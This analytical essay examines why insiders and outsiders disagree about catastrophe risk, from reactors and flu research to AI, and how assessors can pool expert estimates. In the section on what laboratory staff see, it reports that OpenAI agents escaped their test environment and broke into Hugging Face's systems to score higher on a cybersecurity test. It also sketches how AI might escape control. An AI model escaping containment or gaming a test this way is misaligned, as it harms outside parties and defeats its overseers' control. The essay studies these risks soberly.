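Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as "fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Warning that a product might overpower humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and a company that admits the danger may look like the safest one to trust. Fear can also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

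Little besides the timing supports the theory that the warnings were marketing. Coxon resigned to accuse both Anthropic and OpenAI of irresponsibility. Hubinger told potential investors that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Supporting posts came from OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. The estimates also predate the share sale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Hinton's range of 10% to 20% has been public for years. The warnings would also have been risky as marketing, since Senator Bernie Sanders was already proposing to ban superintelligence.

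Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, answered the charge by writing that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that many colleagues would too. Zeteo's writers asked whether they would really do so once the shares were worth billions. The question is fair, because Thomas risks nothing by making an offer that nobody can accept. But it applies more strongly to the employees who said nothing, since anyone holding shares in an AI company has a financial reason not to alarm buyers and regulators.

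Confidentiality rules also put pressure on staff to stay quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

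Dismissal is the most direct threat. In the best-known recent example, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

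Outsiders do not have the evidence to decide who is right, but the effect on colleagues may matter more for interpreting what AI staff say in public. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety. That could happen even if the company had good grounds for the firings, because employees who cannot see the details have to guess which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe.

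These pressures probably make the public record unrepresentative in two ways. Some worried employees stay quiet because they fear the consequences, so the number of warnings may understate how many are worried. Those who speak anyway are likely to be the ones with the highest estimates, because they have the most reason to accept the consequences, so the probabilities they give may overstate what a typical employee believes. An anonymous survey of the companies' staff, with a known response rate, would be much better evidence than public posts or their absence.

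Government officials who criticize or defend the companies have their own interests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury's argument against a pause: "the Chinese won't pause". An official who believes that has a reason to doubt estimates that would make a pause look necessary.

### What laboratory staff can see

Staff at AI companies see models before the public does, sometimes months before. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release, some of LEAP's forecasters took this as evidence that AI now had dangerous abilities. They had to infer this from the company's behaviour, whereas its staff could test the model. Employees also see failed training runs, unpublished test results, and how much of the company's research AI already does. The last matters especially because Coxon and Christiano both said they feared AI improving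 itself.

They also see accidents. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the environment the company had built for them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had long favoured rapid development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said the industry might have to pace itself.

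Altman's reaction may reflect tacit knowledge. Anyone can read that an agent broke out of a test, but the test's designers also knew how confident they had been that it would contain the agent. Outsiders heard about this incident because it affected other companies. They might never have heard about an escape with no effects outside OpenAI, so their count of near misses is probably too low by an amount they cannot estimate.

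But the probability of extinction also depends on whether AI will escape control for good, whether governments will react in time, and whether an AI could kill everyone if that were its goal. Laboratory work helps answer the first question but gives little insight into how governments behave. None of the September posts offered private evidence about how billions of people would die. Fouchier's knowledge of his own flu laboratory was limited in the same way.

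Based on research on other technologies, O'Donovan and his colleagues expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step removed. Wolfe's refusal to give a probability of extinction fits that pattern. Hubinger's "above 10%" may fit it too because, as Axios points out, people inside a laboratory can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. An airline passenger who heard the same number from a safety engineer would take it as a measured failure rate.

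Much of what staff know also becomes public fairly soon. Outsiders could read METR's result for Mythos in May, while LEAP's survey was still open. If the insiders' alarm came mainly from the abilities of unreleased models, outsiders' estimates should rise towards theirs as those models are released. The superforecasters' higher expectations of AI's impact in 2026 are consistent with this, but they are forecasts of how important AI will be, not of whether it will kill people.

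## How far selection, incentives and tacit knowledge explain the gaps

Each ratio in this table is the higher estimate divided by the lower one.

| Case | Who gave the higher number | Rough ratio | The record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | Critics of the industry, though few gave a figure | 3, comparing the accident record with the engineers' 1 in 20,000 | Cores melted in three accidents |
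| 2008 crisis | Lehman's mortgage analysts, compared with the ratings of CDOs | 26 | Investors lost money on about 90% of top-rated CDO slices from 2006 |
| Modified flu viruses | An epidemiologist and a biosecurity specialist, compared with a virologist | 40 million | No known pandemic from such a virus |
| Epidemics | Specialists, compared with the public on Covid-19 and superforecasters on engineered pathogens | 1.5 for British Covid deaths, 4 for an engineered pandemic | Covid deaths exceeded both medians; no engineered pandemic |
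| Nuclear war | Weapons-policy specialists, compared with superforecasters | 5 | No nuclear war |
| Climate | Natural scientists, compared with mainstream economists | 30 | Warming has not reached the 3°C in the question |
| AI, 2022 tournament | AI experts, compared with superforecasters | 6 | No catastrophe, but AI advanced faster than either group expected |
| AI, later surveys | Leaders in existential risk and AI safety, compared with published AI researchers | 5 | No catastrophe |

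The people who ran the reactors, the mortgage desks and the flu laboratory gave the low estimates, while in the other five cases the people who study the danger gave the high ones. Selection and incentives both predict this, so the pattern doesn't help us choose between them. Neither easily explains why some people who build AI also warn about it.

The gap between groups is also a small part of the disagreement. If the logarithms of the answers in the 2024 nuclear survey follow a bell curve, group membership accounts for only about a tenth of their variation. An explanation of the whole gap between the medians could therefore leave most individual disagreements unexplained.

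### Who goes into safety work

Suppose 100 of a field's 1,000 researchers think the field has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other 900 put the chance at 1%. If 20% of the worried researchers and 1% of the unworried ones go into safety work, the field will have 20 worried safety specialists and nine unworried ones. The specialists' median estimate will be 30%, compared with 1% for the whole field, even if none of them has learned anything new about the risk.

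The median is a poor guide to how strong the selection was. Unworried researchers outnumber worried ones nine to one, so the specialists' median stays at 1% until worried researchers are more than nine times as likely as unworried ones to enter safety work, and then it jumps to 30%. The mean rises more gradually as selection gets stronger. In this example it is 21% for the specialists and 3.9% for the field.

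Selection can also affect who answers a survey. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others reply to a survey of the whole field, the median is still 1%, but the mean more than doubles to 8.3%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, selection may therefore distort the median of 5% less than the mean of 16.2%.

Safety specialists can reasonably reply that they entered the field because they had examined the evidence. Suppose all 1,000 researchers started at 1%, and 100 of them moved to 30% after months of study. If the same 20 worried and nine unworried people then took safety jobs, a survey of specialists would give the same results as before, but the 30% estimates would be conclusions from that study instead of starting assumptions.

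The weight that conclusion deserves depends partly on how many others studied the same arguments and stayed at 1%. If 100 people became worried, that is nearly everyone who studied the arguments if only 110 did, but one in ten if all 1,000 did. A survey of specialists misses most of the people who were not persuaded, because they had no reason to change jobs.

To separate selection from learning, researchers would need to record people's estimates before they choose a field. If future safety specialists already give 30% as students, selection explains their later median. If their estimates rise after they start work, they may have learned something, or they may have absorbed their colleagues' opinions. Researchers would also need to question people who leave, because if specialists quit when they stop worrying, the median of those who remain stays high whatever the evidence. None of the surveys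 in the eight cases followed people into and out of a field.

The 2023 collaboration between people concerned about AI and sceptics came closest to such a test. The sceptics barely changed their views after weeks of studying the arguments, though the organisers had picked them for their scepticism. The tournament found that people worried about AI also worried about nuclear and biological risks. This further supports selection, since a pessimistic temperament could also draw someone to work on existential risk.

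Selection is a weaker explanation for why people failed to foresee the 2008 crisis. Optimists about housing may have gone to work on mortgage desks, but most economists at the International Monetary Fund, who had not chosen that work, missed the danger too. Who joined the business cannot explain a mistake that people outside it also made.

### Lying, motivated belief and silence

Someone who benefits from a low estimate of the probability of catastrophe may lie about what they believe, come to believe the low estimate (motivated belief), or say nothing about a higher one. A liar's private decisions will contradict their public estimate, while someone with a motivated belief will stake their own money on theirs. Silence is easiest to detect when an organisation's internal documents turn out to show more concern than anything it published.

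By this test, most of the mortgage managers who bought second homes during the boom were probably not lying. TEPCO seems more likely to have kept quiet about what it knew, since its staff discussed the possibility of a higher tsunami internally long before the company explained its findings to the regulator.

People may also stay quiet to protect their influence. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) drew on 24 interviews with scientists, officials and advisers about infectious disease models. Much of the material concerned the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak among British livestock, when the government used models to justify culling animals on farms next to infected ones. Some modellers feared that if they were open about their uncertainty, officials would ignore advice the modellers thought was good. One said, "It's very dangerous to say you don't believe this model before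 you start."

The same scientist could also sound confident or doubtful depending on the audience. One research paper stated that a model could in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected. A report to the government the following year, which shared an author with the paper, described results for individual farms as too uncertain to be much use. Both documents could be honest, since the paper presented evidence for a new method and the report reviewed how officials should use such methods. But an outsider who read only the paper would have trusted the model far too much.

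### Employers, disciplines and judgements of risk

Several surveys have compared scientists who work on the same hazard for different employers. For *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, Lynn (1986) interviewed 136 American physicians and hygienists who specialised in occupational health. Of those employed in industry, 80% thought carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm, compared with 37% of those in government. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological evidence either way.

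The choice of how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones can change a probability enormously. Suppose a chemical gives cancer to 10% of people at a high dose. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, one ten-thousandth of that dose gives cancer to 1 person in 100,000. If the chemical is harmless below some threshold and the smaller dose is under it, the risk is zero. Two scientists who agree on every measurement could therefore disagree about whether there is any risk at all.

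Smaller choices also add up. The academy's committee identified nearly 50 points in a risk assessment at which a scientist has to choose between several plausible options. If the effects of 50 choices multiplied, and each choice shifted the result by 10% in the same direction, the final figure would change by a factor of 117. No single choice would look dishonest, and the analyst might not notice the pattern. Fouchier's estimate for the flu laboratory was lower than his critics' by a factor of 40 million, an average of about ninefold for each of its eight steps. Slight biases can't explain a gap that large, although two of the steps account for a factor of 10,000 between them.

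Belief in thresholds was associated with other attitudes as well as with employer. Lynn found that industry scientists were more politically conservative. Of the scientists who believed in thresholds, 74% thought that events such as the Three Mile Island accident had led people to exaggerate the risks of technology, compared with 39% of those who did not. Conservative scientists may prefer to work for companies, or working for a company may make scientists more conservative. But 89% of the industry scientists supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose as a result, so they were not simply repeating what suited their employers.

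In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic found a similar division among 170 members of the Society of Toxicology. Those working in industry thought chemicals were less harmful than their colleagues in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident in animal tests as a guide to human health, but tended to be less confident than the others when a test suggested that a chemical caused cancer.

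A strong prior opinion can make people trust a method more when it gives one answer than another, even if they have no financial interest in the result. The industry toxicologists' apparent trust in animal studies until the results were unwelcome may therefore not be motivated belief, because an unbiased person who thinks few chemicals are dangerous should also be slower to accept an alarming result. Suppose a test flags 80% of the chemicals that cause cancer in people and 20% of those that don't. Someone who thinks 20% of chemicals cause cancer should give a flagged one a 50% chance of doing so, while someone who thinks 5% do should give it only 17%. The public had no employer's interests to protect, yet it also trusted animal studies selectively, giving them much more credence when they found evidence of cancer.

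Later surveys extended these findings to other countries. In Canada, *Intuitive Toxicology II* linked toxicologists' technical judgements to their employer, but also to their gender and worldview. *Evaluating chemical risks*, which analysed 312 questionnaires from British toxicologists, found that those in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities, and that women were more concerned about risks than men.

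Views of risk also differ by discipline. *Politics and scientific expertise* compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers, mainly on nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. A biologist and a physicist at the same university have the same employer, so this difference probably comes from who enters each discipline or what it teaches them. Where scientists worked made a separate difference. Those in universities and in state and local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants.

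The federal scientists' position is interesting because the government scientists in Lynn's study were the most cautious group on carcinogens. In the United States, the federal government is responsible for disposing of the most dangerous nuclear waste, and the states might have to host it. An employer's goals may therefore affect its scientists' views more than whether it is public or private.

All five surveys recorded people's views at one point in their careers, so they can't show whether optimists took jobs in industry or jobs in industry made people optimistic. A study that followed scientists as they changed employers could distinguish the two. The surveys also measured mostly attitudes, so they can't show how much an employer raises or lowers someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

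### Incentive stories that work in both directions

A critic can easily invent an incentive for almost any estimate. The critic can say that AI safety specialists who give a high probability are protecting their funding, and that those who give a low one want to stay on good terms with the AI companies. Similarly, the critic can accuse staff who warn about their employer's product of advertising its power, and staff who call it safe of protecting their shares.

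Evidence supports an explanation only to the extent that the explanation made it more probable than the alternatives did. Suppose an explanation based on incentives gives high and low estimates of the probability of catastrophe a 50% chance each, and a rival explanation does the same. Then neither a high nor a low estimate changes the odds between the two explanations.

Researchers can test an incentive explanation only if they name the interest and the direction of its effect before anyone sees the estimates, or predict that an estimate will change when the interest does. Tetlock and colleagues made such a prediction when they suspected that proliferation specialists would exaggerate the danger, but it failed. Fouchier's case fits an incentive explanation better, because he described the virus in less alarming terms once critics were trying to stop the research.

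Incentives also don't explain the Covid-19 forecasts. The statisticians and doctors in the British survey had no obvious stake in whether the death toll was high or low, yet their forecasts of infections were 16 times the public's and much closer to the truth.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher and who summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but can't explain how. In an earlier book, Polanyi gave the example of riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall steers towards the fall, in a curve whose tightness depends on the lean and the speed. A physicist can write this as a formula, but most cyclists have never seen it, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

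Much of what insiders knew in the eight cases was not tacit in this sense. For example, the early estimates of Covid-19 fatality rates and Lehman's scenarios for mortgage losses had been published.

Discussion should close a gap that comes from information people can put into words, but not one that comes from tacit knowledge. The gap in the AI tournament lasted through four months of discussion, but that could also be due to stubbornness. A more informative test is to ask insiders to forecast something close to their daily work. Virologists did this for the trial of laboratory beginners and showed no sign of an advantage.

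*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a comparison of developing a general-purpose AI model to growing a brain or biological cells, rather than building an aeroplane. Developers can barely explain why a model made one decision and not another, and they can't be sure from watching it in the laboratory how it will behave elsewhere.

Tacit knowledge may still explain part of the gap. Dog trainers can anticipate what a dog will do without understanding its brain, and people who work with AI models every day may develop a similar feel for them. A trainer finds out within seconds whether a guess was right. AI developers also get fast feedback on whether a model can write a program or pass a test, so their intuition about next year's abilities may be good, but they have had no such practice at predicting whether humans will lose control of AI.

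### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that the people least uncertain about a technology are managers and others who are committed to it but only use the results. The people who produce the knowledge are moderately uncertain, because they have seen its awkward measurements and doubtful assumptions. Opponents, and people committed to a rival technology, are the most uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users are at the bottom of a trough.

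The trough describes how certain people are rather than how high their estimates are, but the two are connected when the accepted risk is small. Suppose a manager is sure that the official figure of 1 in 100,000 is correct. An engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that it is correct and a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100. The engineer's overall estimate is then about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the manager's, even though the engineer also thinks the official figure is probably correct.

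The 2008 crash fits well because the CDO analysts MacKenzie later studied worked with bonds that a separate group had modelled. Fukushima fits too, because managers kept the lower tsunami estimate after engineers had calculated a higher one. The Shuttle fits less neatly, because the engineers who made its engines gave an estimate of the risk of failure that was closer to that of NASA's managers than to that of NASA's engineers.

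Other cases don't fit the trough. Rasmussen's team and Fouchier produced knowledge, yet both understated how uncertain their results were. A supporter of the theory could reply that the largest factors in Fouchier's calculation concerned how patients spread flu, and that he produced knowledge about the virus but only used knowledge about epidemics. But if supporters can reclassify people like this after seeing their answers, the trough has the same weakness as an incentive story that can explain opposite answers.

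The Covid-19 survey is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Members of the public were further from the science than the experts, but their ranges were not wide enough to make up for it and contained the outcome much less often than the experts' ranges did. The superforecasters' low estimates for AI do not fit either, since superforecasters neither develop the technology nor have any particular commitment to it.

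Evidence from outside the eight cases is mixed too. *Experts’ and Novices’ Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* reports that experts saw knowledge as less certain than novices did, even though they rated their own knowledge more highly. Christley and colleagues' modellers also knew their models' weaknesses well. The officials who relied on those models felt poorly placed to judge them, and one interviewee quoted a colleague as saying of one model, "Everyone knew it was crap, but nobody knew why". But some officials wanted to know more about the uncertainties, unlike MacKenzie's committed users.

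Myanna Lahsen studied the scientists who build computer models of the global climate and found that they were sometimes worse than some users at identifying a model's shortcomings. Working closely on something exposes people to its problems, but it can also make them attached to it. It was also hard to separate builders from users, because people in several places had built different parts of each model.

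### Different reference classes

People can also disagree because they compare the danger with different past events. TEPCO's managers and engineers compared it with different earthquakes. Some forecasters of nuclear war counted years of peace, while others counted near misses. In the AI collaboration, some participants compared AI with earlier technologies and others with the arrival of humans.

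Most people give some weight to both kinds of comparison, and the weights can matter more than the estimates. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk of extinction is 0.1% if AI resembles earlier technologies and 50% if it resembles the arrival of a more intelligent species. Someone who gives the second comparison a weight of 5% arrives at a risk of 2.6%, while someone who gives it 40% arrives at 20%. They can't determine which weight is right by counting past disasters.

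Reference classes explain less of the disagreement about natural pandemics, where the tournament's teams mostly started from similar historical rates and the two groups still disagreed. In the flu dispute, the choice of infection record accounted for very little of the gap.

Incentives may also affect the choice of reference class, even when the disagreement looks technical. For example, a manager who would have to pay for a breakwater has a reason to prefer the class with smaller waves.

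### Trust in long arguments

The case for an AI catastrophe has many steps. AI must become much more capable, pursue goals that people did not intend, escape control and be able to do enormous harm. Some people find no specific mistake in this argument and still don't believe it, because they think long arguments that nobody can test usually go wrong somewhere.

Doubting the argument as a whole differs from giving each step a low probability. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 30% if the argument is sound and 0.1% otherwise. If one gives the argument a 90% chance of being sound and the other gives it 2%, they should estimate the risk at 27% and 0.7% respectively. Their estimates differ by a factor of nearly 40, even though they don't disagree about any particular step. This would explain why the AI sceptics could state their opponents' arguments accurately and hardly change their estimates.

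Distrust of long arguments may also help to explain why the gap changes direction between fields. In the reactor and flu cases, the long argument was for safety. Suppose a calculation with many steps puts a laboratory's risk at 1 in a million a year, while the general accident record suggests 1 in 1,000. Someone who fully trusts the calculation will give 1 in a million, but someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that it is worthless, and would then rely on the general record, will give about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as high. The same distrust that lowers an estimate of AI risk therefore raises an estimate of reactor or laboratory risk. CDO ratings also depended on a long, two-stage chain of modelling, and investors who distrusted it would have given higher probabilities of default.

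Some evidence also goes against this explanation. On natural pandemics, superforecasters trusted an argument about modern medicine enough to move further from the historical record than the specialists did. People who worry more about AI also tend to worry more about other dangers, which suggests a general pessimism, not just trust in one argument.

A direct test of whether distrust of long arguments explains the gaps would be fairly easy. Researchers could give the same people a long argument for danger and a long argument for safety, both on unfamiliar subjects, and record how far each one moves their estimates from a simple historical rate. If distrust is the explanation, people who resist one argument should usually resist the other. If they accept whichever argument is reassuring, temperament is the better explanation.

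### How the explanations fit the cases

In the table, "partly" means an explanation accounts for some of the gap or has weak evidence, and "untested" means nobody has collected the evidence needed to judge it.

| Case | Selection | Incentives | Tacit knowledge | Reference class | Trust in long arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | Untested | Partly | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| 2008 crisis | Fails | Partly | Fails | Fits | Partly |
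| Modified flu viruses | Untested | Partly | Partly | Partly | Fits |
| Epidemics | Partly | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly |
| Nuclear war | Partly | Partly | Untested | Fits | Untested |
| Climate | Untested | Untested | Fails | Partly | Partly |
| AI, 2022 tournament | Fits | Untested | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| AI, later surveys | Fits | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested |

Covid-19 is the main reason the epidemics row fits so poorly. The experts there knew more, and much of what they knew had been published. Selection better explains the higher estimates for engineered pandemics, because the organisers recruited specialists partly through groups that work on existential risk. The natural scientists' average for climate seems to have come from two people, too few to show how scientists in general form their views.

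Tacit knowledge is the weakest of the three explanations. It may explain part of Fouchier's confidence in his own laboratory and some of what AI company staff believe about their unreleased models, but there is no case in which it clearly produced most of the gap. Incentives have some support in five cases but do not fully explain the gap in any of them. The evidence for incentives is strongest where a particular person or company had something to lose and kept quiet or changed position.

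Reference classes and distrust of long arguments fit more cases partly because they describe the reasoning behind an estimate, but they do not explain why someone reasons that way. People who distrust long arguments may be more likely to become forecasters than AI safety researchers. If so, selection would have caused the gap between the two groups' estimates by making forecasters, on average, more distrustful of long arguments.

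## How an AI risk assessment can weight insiders and outsiders

Nobody knows how much of the disagreement about AI comes from selection, incentives or knowledge, so an assessor cannot correct for one group's bias and ignore the other's. A government or company that wants a single figure has to combine the two groups' estimates, and the formula it uses can affect the result as much as its choice of whom to ask.

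### Two ways to take an average

At the end of the 2023 collaboration on AI risk, the median concerned participant gave a 20% probability of existential catastrophe and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The simple average is about 10%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which for two people is the square root of the product of their odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012, so the geometric mean is about 0.017, or a probability of 1.7%. Both methods give the two sides equal weight, but the simple average is about six times as high.

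The averaging rule matters less when the estimates are closer. The 2022 tournament's median estimates for extinction from AI were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Their simple average is 1.7%. The geometric mean of their odds, 0.0309 and 0.0038, converts to a probability of 1.1%.

An assessor can also weight the groups unequally. In the geometric version, the assessor raises each group's odds to the power of its weight before multiplying. The table shows this calculation for 20% and 0.12%.

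| Weight on the concerned group | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

The simple average makes sense if one of the estimates is right and the assessor can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it with the example of someone who is willing to trust two experts, who say 1% and 10%, but doesn't know which to believe. The case for it is clearest when the estimates are far apart. If one engineer says that a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says 1 in a trillion, the geometric mean is about 1 in a million, even though a sensible driver would stay off the bridge.

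People who prefer the geometric mean point out that the simple average barely changes when a very low estimate falls further. If the sceptics lowered theirs from 0.12% to 0.012%, the simple average would stay at 10%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%. This sensitivity is useful if the sceptics have learned something, but dangerous if they are merely overconfident. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else said.

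The geometric mean also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both groups agree that some news should multiply the odds of catastrophe by five. The geometric mean then gives 8% whether the assessor pools the estimates before or after updating on the news. The simple average gives 36% if the assessor pools before updating and 28% if after. These two figures match only if the assessor also shifts weight towards the group that had thought the news more likely.

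On about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean had a slightly better average Brier score than the simple average, 0.117 against 0.122. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the scores by more than switching from the simple average to the geometric mean did. But Metaculus accepted only forecasts between 1% and 99%, so this comparison can't show which average is better for estimates as low as 0.12%.

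The two sides in the 2023 study had incompatible pictures of what AI will do. They were more like the two engineers than like two people who each hold part of the evidence, which favours the simple average in this case. But giving each picture a 50% chance of being right is still a guess, and an assessor would want a better reason for the weights.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which weights experts by their performance. Before using the experts' judgements, the analyst tests them on seed questions. These are questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, but the experts do not. Analysts have applied the model to volcanoes, ice sheets and nuclear safety.

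For each seed question, an expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. The numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values across all the seed questions.

The calibration score measures how well the results match those percentages. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formula. For each of the four bins, the analyst calculates s × ln(s/p), where s is the fraction of true values that fell in the bin and p is the fraction that should have. The analyst then adds the four results and multiplies the sum by 2N, where N is the number of true values. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would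 get a total at least this high, which the analyst finds in a standard chi-squared table using three degrees of freedom.

An expert's information score is higher when their ranges are narrower. The analyst sets a scale for each question that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. The score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four bins, averaged over the questions, where p is the probability assigned to a bin and r is the fraction of the scale the bin covers. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the scale scores zero.

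The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores to get that expert's weight, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. In this invented example, two experts answer 20 seed questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Usual 90% range | 20 to 80 | 40 to 60 |
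| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Weight | 95% | 5% |

The confident expert's 90% ranges missed eight times out of 20, when two misses would be normal. Ranges a third as wide raise the information score fivefold, but this cannot make up for a calibration score a hundred times lower. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score, choosing the one that gives the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions. This minimum would probably reduce the confident expert's weight to zero.

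Most experts do badly on this test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three-quarters of 530 experts had calibration scores below 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that in early comparisons, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. Those comparisons used Cooke's own scoring formula. They also scored the combined forecasts on the same seed questions that had set the weights, which gave performance weights an advantage.

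In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how well the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights, and whether it gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly. To test performance, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could be luck.

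Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to the method. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, which makes the combined forecast 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head instead gives the missing head a 32% chance.

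They used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later expanded the set and found the same in 42 of 49 studies, a result that would occur by chance less than once in a million.

These tests still used Cooke's formula, which multiplies calibration by information. On new questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, but the performance-weighted forecasts scored higher overall because they were narrower, which raised their information score. That may suit an engineer who wants a usable range. But a catastrophe lies at the far end of the range, where a narrower forecast with slightly worse calibration could be less useful than an equally weighted one.

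A simpler measure gives the method some support. Cooke and colleagues compared how far different forecasts were from the true values. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 65% larger than the best performance-weighted forecast and 46% larger than an equally weighted combination of the experts' full ranges. So most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. The performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 11%, and this comparison again used the questions that had set the weights.

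The small number of questions is another weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten seed questions, a typical number, are too few to show whether an expert is well calibrated. Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In one study of ice sheets, leaving out three of the 16 seed questions could move an expert's weight from zero to 100% for seven of the 20 experts.

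Cooke and colleagues answer that differences between experts are too consistent to be luck. They randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members, 1,000 times per study. If experts did not differ in skill, about two or three of the 49 panels should have had a higher average calibration score than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. This is good evidence that experts differ, though seed questions that share a cause could make it look stronger than it is, because an expert who is right about the cause will be right about many questions at once.

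In Calleo's simulations, when the answers were strongly related, the usual formula for the calibration score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions seemed to contain only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

### Seed questions for an AI catastrophe

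An assessor will never have a set of past AI catastrophes to test people on, so seed questions could only be about things that might lead to a catastrophe or prevent one.

| What the assessment needs | Possible seed questions |
|---|---|
| How capable AI will become | How long a software task will the next model complete? What will it score on a test nobody has published? |
| How often safeguards fail | How many hours will outside testers need to get past a new model's safeguards? What share of planted rule-breaking will a monitoring system catch? |
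| How well society responds | How many days will companies take to fix a serious software flaw? How many countries will require outside testing by a given date? |

Laboratory staff already know some of these answers, so an assessor would have to ask about results that nobody has yet, such as tests on a model still in training. The questions also need to be close to the experts' work, so a general-knowledge quiz would be a poor way to choose between an AI researcher and a superforecaster. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an early experiment in which teachers at a technical college scored better than students on technical questions.

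As in the 2022 tournament, the answers to questions about AI capabilities mostly depend on the same thing, the speed of AI progress. Calleo derives that, with the usual three numbers per question and an underlying correlation of at least ρ between every pair of answers, the seed questions can't be worth more than about 3.7/ρ independent ones, however many the assessor asks. The limit is about 15 at a correlation of 0.25 and about 7 at 0.5. A mixture of questions from all three rows of the table would do better than a long list from the first.

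Good scores on seed questions, which have known answers and are used to test experts, would be a reason to trust an AI researcher's forecast of next year's models or a security specialist's estimate of how quickly companies fix flaws. But there are no seed questions about the last step, from a loss of control to hundreds of millions of deaths.

The method also takes much more work than the surveys that produced most of the current figures for AI. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending questionnaires to many experts and hoping enough reply. They recommend interviews or supervised meetings instead, and say the hardest part is finding analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it.

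### Why a larger group should not always count for more

Without performance scores, an assessor might give each person one vote. This favours the larger group, even if its members all got their opinion from the same few sources. The opinions of ten people who all believed the same report are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

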